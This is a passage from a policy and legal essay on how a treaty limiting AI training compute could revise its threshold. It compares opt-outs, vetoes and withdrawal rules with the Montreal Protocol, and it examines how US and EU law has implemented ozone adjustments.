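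Meyer also warns that states that never intend to accept an obligation can still shape it for those that do. When members of the International Criminal Court negotiated over the crime of aggression in 2010, governments that were unlikely to ratify the result obtained a weaker text. In a compute treaty, states that will never train a frontier model might instead vote for a very strict limit.

### Binding votes and opt-outs

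An opt-out avoids most of the dispute over consent. A change adopted by the majority binds every party that does not object within a set time. Bastid-Burdeau and Fitzmaurice explain that this works better than ratification for technical rules because the new rule has a definite starting date, a government has to act to escape it, and other governments may press it not to opt out. Shipping treaties have used the method for decades. According to Bélanger and Morin, the parties to the main convention on safety at sea have amended it 58 times.

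The method can also bind governments that were not paying attention. Bastid-Burdeau and Fitzmaurice note that poorer countries have struggled to keep up with frequent changes to shipping rules. After the first amendments to the safety convention in 1981, Brazil reported that it could not comply on time and proposed its own schedule. A small country without AI specialists could miss its chance to object to a new compute limit.

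The greater danger is that the states whose participation matters most will object. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, began with 12 substances, and its parties later added 20. States can opt out of these additions, and some do so routinely. When Bélanger and Morin wrote, China had accepted 11 of the 20, India eight and Australia none, but all three were still members in good standing.

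Bélanger and Morin suggest counting the pairs of states to which each version of a treaty applies. A treaty with six members has 15 pairs, and if one state opts out, the old rules still govern five of them. The same count would badly understate the damage to a compute treaty if the United States opted out. In a treaty with 120 members, its opt-out would affect 119 of the 7,140 pairs, or less than 2%, but would exempt about three-quarters of the world's compute.

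The choice between an opt-out and a veto should depend on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold only requires developers to report large training runs, an opt-out is tolerable, because reports from 118 countries are useful even when two are missing. If it forbids training above a certain size, letting the states capable of such training opt out defeats the purpose. A veto would then be better. It also lets one state refuse a new limit, but the old limit stays in force for everyone, so the two rivals remain under the same rule. If one rival opts out while the other has to obey the new limit, the other will probably opt out too.

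Expelling states that do not accept a change makes even less sense. Under the timber agreement, once enough members have ratified an amendment, the others have 90 days to ratify it or lose their membership. A timber treaty can survive losing a small importer, but a compute treaty that expelled the United States would no longer bind the state whose restraint it most needed.

### Why one missing state matters more for AI

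Most pollution adds up across countries, so if ten countries each emit a tenth of a chemical and nine stop, emissions fall by 90%. The tenth country is a minor problem, and there is usually time to persuade it because the damage builds up over years.

With frontier AI, the result depends on how likely a single developer is to cause a disaster. Suppose *n* countries each have a developer that trains models above the limit, and each developer has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

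1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A single state outside the treaty matters more when the technology is more dangerous. If ten countries each have one developer, and each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is 65%. Persuading nine of the countries to stop lowers the risk to 10%, which removes about 85% of the danger, much as it would with a pollutant. If each developer's chance is 90%, a disaster is almost certain with ten developers and still 90% likely with one, so persuading nine countries to stop achieves very little.

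These probabilities are invented, and real developers' risks are not independent. Competition would make the problem worse. If one country alone kept training frontier models, it could gain an advantage in weapons, cyberattacks and scientific research, so its rivals would have a strong reason to abandon the limit. By contrast, countries that kept using CFCs got cheaper refrigerators, which did not threaten their neighbours.

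A state with no large data centres could stay outside the treaty without doing any immediate harm, but it could build one quickly. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months. A compute treaty should therefore try to include countries that could afford such a site, even if they have no AI companies today.

### Leaving the treaty

An outvoted state that cannot opt out can still withdraw from the treaty, which limits what a majority can demand. Finke assumes that the members of a compute treaty cannot shut down each other's chips and that sanctions would do little to a great power. States would then comply mainly to protect their reputation for keeping their word, and a lawful withdrawal would probably damage that reputation less than open cheating.

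No state has left the Montreal Protocol, but states have left other agreements that restricted valuable technology or industry. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles, and it has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty on nuclear arsenals, without formally leaving.

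None of these states left because a majority had imposed a new limit on it, so we can't tell from the record how often that would happen. But the record does show that great powers leave when they think a treaty no longer serves their security. The ozone treaty's record of keeping all its members is weaker evidence than it looks that outvoted states will stay, since its members have adopted their adjustments by consensus.

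The United States and China would also each have a strong reason to stay in a compute treaty, because if one left, the other would have little reason to stay. An outvoted power therefore has to compare the new limit with no limit on its rival. It may well accept a stricter rule than it wanted, provided it trusts that its rival is obeying the same one. The majority can tighten the limit until the outvoted power would prefer an open race, but nobody knows where that point is, and the outvoted government has an incentive to exaggerate how close it is.

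#### How much notice to require

Finke recommends that a state be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He based the period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to train at the limit. The fastest data centre took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period is short for a treaty, since only 28% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had shorter ones.

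The same period would make it easy for a state to escape the result of a vote it lost. Suppose a new limit takes effect three months after its adoption. A state that gave notice on the day of the vote would have to obey the new limit for one month. If the limit applies only to training that starts after it takes effect, the state could begin a large run under the old limit and finish it after leaving. After leaving, it could also complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in just under four months, using 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second.

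A year's notice, as in the ozone treaty, would close this gap but leave members exposed in the emergency that worries Finke. A treaty could allow four months' notice when a non-member approaches the frontier and require a year otherwise. Older arms treaties let a state leave after "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, and in practice each state judges this for itself. A compute treaty could add that losing a vote is not such an event. A determined government would find another justification, but it would have to state it publicly.

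#### Making it easier to stay

A temporary deferral could give an outvoted state an alternative to leaving. It might keep the old limit for six months, with inspectors present, while the parties reviewed the evidence again. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the largest run allowed under the old limit would, by the end of the delay, be equivalent to one 2.4 times as large at the start. That is probably worth accepting to keep a leading AI power in the treaty, as long as a state can defer each change only once.

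Under Finke's own proposal, the limit would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The parties could then extend it by two years. A government that disliked a new limit could wait for the term to end instead of withdrawing. But developers would also know the end date, and they could stockpile chips and prepare large training runs to start when the limit expires.

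Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, notice from one member ended the treaty for all of them two years later, so no navy had to fear being the last one restrained. Japan gave notice in the 1930s and the limits lapsed. A compute treaty would be safer if it allowed the remaining frontier states to suspend their limits when another one leaves, but didn't require them to, because automatic termination would let a single government end the limits for everyone.

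### Whether the ozone treaty's advantages exist for AI

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits without driving any state out partly because conditions were very favourable, and some of those conditions also hold for AI.

CFCs and AI models differ most in whether they can be replaced. A company that gave up CFCs could sell another coolant that did the same job. A forbidden AI model can have no harmless substitute if its danger comes from its general ability. But a smaller model would do for many tasks, and better training methods keep making small models more useful, which reduces the burden of a low limit.

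Trade measures could be stronger for AI than they were for ozone. Stanford HAI reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A country cut off from that supply could not quickly replace it, whereas a country outside the ozone treaty could build its own CFC plant. A ban on chip exports to states that left the treaty would be a serious threat to most of them. It would be much less of a threat to the United States, which already has most of the chips and is home to the companies that design them. China is somewhere in between, because Huawei's market share is small but growing. Taiwan might not be able to join the treaty, even though the trade rules would depend on it, because most governments do not recognize it as a state.

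Payments helped to keep developing countries in the ozone treaty. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval, 1999) recounts that donors had promised $393 million for 1991 to 1994. By October 1994 they had paid in $216 million, and only $25 million had reached projects. India threatened to leave unless donors honoured their commitments. China later estimated that it would need $260 million to remove CFCs from its refrigerator factories, and warned that it could not meet its targets without more help.

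No fund of that kind could compensate the leading AI powers. The comparison is rough because the ozone fund pays only the extra cost of switching, but Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, thousands of times the fund's yearly budget. Payments would make more sense for the states without frontier developers, since those states have most of the votes. Miotti's draft has the parties share the benefits of safe AI, and cheap access to approved models might persuade many governments to stay. The Indian case suggests that these governments would threaten to leave if they never got that access.

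Military value is a much bigger problem for a compute treaty than it was for the ozone negotiators. Armies used halons to put out fires, but no country's security depended on having more CFCs than its rivals. Miotti's draft forbids both military and civilian training above the limit, because the limit would be meaningless if it exempted armies. Defence ministries would resist both the ban and the inspections. Arms control treaties are therefore a closer comparison than the Montreal Protocol, and they have a worse record of withdrawals.

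Attitudes could change, however. Finke attributes the acceptance of nuclear inspections to a widespread belief in the 1960s that nuclear war was an intolerable danger. Governments that came to see AI that way would accept more intrusion and probably a stricter voting rule. That belief would also help keep outvoted states in the treaty, because a government that fears the technology itself has less to gain from a race.

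Verification is also harder than it was for ozone, where governments had only a few factories to watch. A majority might set a compute limit too low for inspectors to check.

An outvoted state could also stay in the treaty and cheat, which is worse than withdrawing openly because the other members get no notice. Finke warns that violations become more likely if an agreement leaves its members too little control over their own affairs. Some researchers propose chips that run only with permission from several countries, so that any member could halt another's training. This would make cheating and sudden departure much harder, but governments would have to let foreign rivals switch off their data centres, which is a far greater concession than agreeing to be outvoted.

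## Giving a revised number force in national law

An adjustment binds governments, but companies normally have to obey only national law. Each government therefore has to put the new number into its own law. Until it does, a company can legally exceed the treaty's limit while its government is in breach.

Suppose the parties to a compute treaty lower the threshold for banned runs from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, effective 1 March, and a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for April. If the national statute still forbids only runs above 10^26, the regulator has no legal ground to stop it. The United States and the European Union have had to close this gap for ozone, and did so in different ways.

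### The Clean Air Act

In 1990 Congress added an ozone title to the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2021), defines the Montreal Protocol as including "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force".

The definition almost certainly covers adjustments made after 1990, because it has no cut-off date and Congress included one when it wanted to freeze the treaty's terms. For example, a 1998 provision on methyl bromide refers to the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998".

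The definition doesn't change any company's limit by itself. That is the job of section 606, which the U.S. Code prints as section 7671e. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must issue a faster phase-out schedule, after public comment, if any one of these conditions holds:

1. Scientific evidence indicates that a faster schedule may be necessary to protect health and the environment.
2. Substitutes make a faster schedule practicable.
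3. The parties have modified the Protocol to include a faster schedule than the Act's.

The third condition doesn't require the EPA to make any judgement about ozone or substitutes. Under section 614(b), the stricter provision governs if the Act and the Protocol conflict, so the EPA can set stricter limits than an adjustment requires but not weaker ones.

#### The CFC rule of 1993

The EPA first used this power for an adjustment after the Copenhagen meeting of November 1992. The Act's schedule would have let a company make CFCs until 2000, with total production from 1994 to 1999 capped at twice its 1986 output. The new rule allowed 25% of the 1986 level in each of 1994 and 1995, and after that only production for exempted uses. It cut the six-year total by three-quarters without a new act of Congress.

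EPA (1993) proposed the rule in March, six months before the adjustments entered into force on 22 September, and published the final version on 10 December. The agency had suggested allowing only 15% in 1995 but settled on 25%, the most the Protocol permitted, partly because a lower figure would have forced owners of existing equipment into expensive conversions. More than 100 million vehicle air conditioners still needed CFC-12. For the solvent methyl chloroform, the agency set a stricter limit than the treaty, allowing 30% in 1995 instead of 50%.

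The agency relied mainly on its own findings about science and substitutes, and cited the treaty change as additional authority. This was prudent because the rule would still have had a basis in domestic law if a court had rejected the link to the treaty.

#### The HCFC rule of 2009

The 2007 adjustment lowered the 2010 limit on US HCFC consumption from 5,334 ODP-weighted tonnes to 3,810. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) turned the national limit into allowances for companies, each covering one kilogram of a particular chemical. An importer uses one consumption allowance per kilogram, and a manufacturer uses both a consumption allowance and a production allowance.

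The adjustment became binding on 14 May 2008. EPA proposed its rule that December and published the final version a year later, 17 days before the new limit began on 1 January 2010. If the agency had missed that date, the existing regulations would have banned all production and import of the two main HCFCs, because companies had no allowances for 2010. Companies had a strong reason to want the rule on time, since a delay would have hurt them rather than the ozone layer.

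According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2013), a court struck down part of the rule in 2010, and the agency was revising the system more than two years later. The case, *Arkema v. EPA*, concerned how the agency treated companies' past trades in allowances, not the adjustment itself. A compute ban would avoid this kind of dispute because it applies the same threshold to every training run and leaves no national quota to divide.

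#### When the treaty becomes looser

Section 606 covers only schedules stricter than the Act's own. If the parties relax a limit, the EPA can relax its rules only as far as the schedule Congress wrote. A compute statute written this way could still hold developers to a limit of 10^25 FLOP after the parties had raised it to 2 × 10^25.

Congress has also used the treaty to limit how strictly the EPA can regulate. Under an earlier EPA rule, methyl bromide production would have ended in 2001. The 1998 provision barred the agency from ending it before 2005 and required a schedule "not more stringent than" the Protocol's as it stood in 1998. If the parties had then moved the phase-out forward again, the EPA would have faced contradictory instructions, because one section froze the schedule and another gave precedence to the stricter rule. A compute statute needs to specify whether the treaty number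 is the weakest limit the regulator may set, the strictest, or both.

### NRDC v. EPA

A US appeals court considered the legal status of later agreements between the parties in a dispute over methyl bromide exemptions. The Protocol banned the pesticide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were "critical". The United States asked to exempt about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, then approved 8,942 tonnes at an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. Companies could make or import 7,659 tonnes of that, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks.

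Under the parties' decisions, countries were also to take all feasible steps to minimize use, and to allow new production only if stocks were insufficient. The EPA authorized the full 7,659 tonnes anyway and let non-critical users draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Evidence suggested that the national stockpile was at least as large as the whole critical-use allocation for 2005, so on NRDC's reading there may have been little need to produce more.

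The court rejected the challenge in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Randolph (2006) wrote for the court that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". The Protocol provided that the parties would agree on exemptions, but it set no conditions for their decisions to interpret. He called this an "agreement to agree", which courts usually don't enforce even in ordinary contracts. If the United States broke such a commitment, other governments could raise the breach in negotiations.

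His example was a treaty with France and Germany to conserve fuel. If the three governments later agreed at a meeting on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American traffic law.

The court adopted this reading out of a constitutional concern. If the decisions were law, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court avoided deciding whether Congress may do either by reading the Act and the Protocol as creating a political commitment.

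#### Why adjustments are different

The parties' decisions on exemptions filled a gap in the treaty, whereas an adjustment replaces a number in its text. Article 2(9) makes adjustments binding. The Clean Air Act includes them in its definition of the Protocol, and section 606 of the Act directs the EPA to act on them. Both sides in the case agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. Randolph also noted that the 2005 phase-out date was an adjustment, and he treated it as part of the Protocol.

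But the case didn't test whether the general definition alone makes an adjustment enforceable, because Congress had legislated separately on methyl bromide. The constitutional worry also applies to adjustments, since the President doesn't sign them and the Senate doesn't vote on them. The best reply is that the Senate approved the procedure along with the treaty, and that an American agency still has to issue the rule. That reply, like the argument from advance consent, is strongest when the treaty narrowly limits what a vote can change.

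A change adopted over a US objection would be an even harder case. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so the US government has never had to enforce one it opposed. A compute treaty that gave the United States a veto would remove this problem, at least for American courts.

Later case law also supports the need for a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in US courts, even though the United States had a treaty obligation to comply with it. A compute treaty without an implementing statute would probably do little to restrain an American company.

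The ruling also affects how a treaty should handle its counting rules. Suppose the text limits training compute to 10^25 FLOP and lets the parties "decide" later how to count compute spent on reinforcement learning. An American court could treat that decision the same way as the methyl bromide conditions, and a developer could ignore it. The regulator would have a much better case if the counting rules were in an annex that the parties change by adjustment, and the statute referred to the annex as adjusted.

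### How the EU took in ozone adjustments

The EU has no equivalent of section 606. It has put adjusted limits into its own regulations, which bind companies in all 27 member states directly, so national parliaments don't have to pass their own laws.

The Council, where the member states' governments vote, adopted Regulation 3952/92 on 30 December 1992, only five weeks after the Copenhagen meeting and almost nine months before the adjustments entered into force. The regulation ended CFC production, except for exempted uses, at the end of 1994, a year earlier than the treaty required. EPA attributed the earlier date partly to Europe's lower dependence on CFCs for cooling.

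The 2007 adjustment took longer. The Commission proposed a new ozone law in August 2008, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it as Regulation 1005/2009 in September 2009. The regulation moved the end of HCFC production from 2025 to 2019.

| Adjustment | Binding on states | US law for companies | European law for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | EPA rule published 10 December 1993 | Council regulation adopted 30 December 1992 |
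| HCFCs, September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | EPA rule in effect from 1 January 2010 | Parliament and Council regulation applied from 1 January 2010 |

Legislatures are therefore not always slower than regulators. Neither needed to hurry in 2009, because the new limit did not take effect until 2010, 27 months after the parties agreed on it. A compute treaty would leave much less time, because a limit delayed that long would already be badly out of date when it began.

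European governments also have some control before an adjustment is adopted. Under the EU's founding treaties, the Council decides what position the EU will take when an international body is about to adopt a legally binding change. The European Parliament only has to be informed at that stage, so it has influence later, when it helps write the regulation.

### The Commission's power over the AI Act threshold

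For its own 10^25 FLOP threshold, the EU has a faster method. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the number by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative vote. Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts named by the member states.
2. It adopts the change and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend the period by another three.
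4. If neither objects, the change enters into force. It can do so sooner if both confirm that they won't object.

An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament, currently 361 of 720, or a qualified majority in the Council, which is based on both the number of states and their populations. Either institution can reject the measure as a whole or revoke the Commission's power, but neither can change the number itself. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Companies have no vote, but may be able to challenge the measure in the EU's courts.

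The period for objections adds a delay of three to six months. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, that is enough to make a new threshold 1.6 to 2.4 times too lax.

The Commission's power to change the threshold would not be enough to carry out a compute treaty. The Commission may change it to reflect the state of the art, which could mean raising it just when the threshold for a treaty ban has to be lowered, and the article does not include an international vote among the reasons for a change. The EU would need a separate provision for a ban on training, though it could reuse the same procedure for objections.

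The United States could not copy that procedure exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision alone. Congress can overturn an agency's rule only by passing a measure that the President signs or by overriding a veto.

### Bills before Congress

Three serious federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bills share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

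It is unclear whether any of the three would let the regulator revise a compute threshold. The powers that Hashim and colleagues describe mostly concern particular models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to creating a general limit that officials can change, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

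The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with a developer's size, along with independent audits and incident reports. That version would have set uniform national standards, but the revised version, from Representative Lori Trahan, leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. A new federal threshold would then exist alongside the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

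### Choosing how the statute follows the treaty

A legislature can carry out a compute treaty by referring to the treaty's number as revised, ordering a regulator to update a national number, or voting on each change itself.

| Technique | Delay after the parties vote | Who can stop the change at home | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute refers to the number as revised | None beyond the treaty's own | The legislature, by changing the statute | A court finds that an international body is making national law |
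| Regulator must update the number | Months, or over two years in the HCFC case | The legislature, or a court that finds a fault in the rule | Lawsuits and missed deadlines |
| Legislature votes each time | Five weeks in the fastest European case, usually much longer | The legislature, by doing nothing | The state breaks the treaty |

A direct reference is the fastest technique, and it also works when the parties raise the limit. But a developer could face penalties under a limit that no national official has adopted. At the least, the government would have to publish each new limit before it took effect. In the United States, a direct reference would also raise the question that the court avoided in *NRDC v. EPA*.

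Requiring a legislative vote on each revision offers the most democratic control, but it largely defeats the purpose of a binding adjustment. Even if the treaty requires no ratification, a legislature can keep the old number in national law by leaving the bill off its agenda. Legislators might also wait to see whether a rival country acts first.

A duty on a regulator is the best default, particularly in the United States. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) offers some support, because the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications charge based on a private company's estimates, partly on the ground that a federal agency kept control of the final figure. An international body differs from a private adviser, but a rule is still easier to defend when a national agency adopts it and gives its own reasons.

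Most of the delay is avoidable. In 1993 the EPA proposed its rule before the adjustments were in force. In 2007 it published data on possible HCFC changes before the parties met. An AI regulator could hold its public consultation during the treaty's notice period, while governments are still negotiating, and issue a final rule soon after the vote. The consultation would have to cover a range of numbers, since the parties may change the figure at the meeting.

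The regulator also needs a reason to finish on time. The HCFC system suggests one, because companies' permission to produce ran out unless the EPA renewed it. A statute for a treaty that requires licences for large training runs could do the same:

A national Act could require the Regulator to issue a rule within [60] days after the Parties adopt an adjustment, setting the national limit at the adjusted limit in Annex A of the Treaty and the national weights at the adjusted weights in Annex B. The rule would take effect on the date the adjustment enters into force, and the Regulator would publish its own assessment of the evidence with the rule. Any licence to begin a training run above [10^24] FLOP would expire on that date unless the Regulator had issued the rule. The Regulator could not use this power to set a limit below [10^24] FLOP, or to regulate an activity that the Treaty did not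 regulate when the Act was passed.

Under the third paragraph, a delay in issuing the rule would stop new large runs but not affect smaller ones. The national statute would impose this ban, so it would not depend on a court's willingness to enforce a number chosen abroad. Developers, including those that had opposed the lower limit, would also have a strong interest in a prompt rule.
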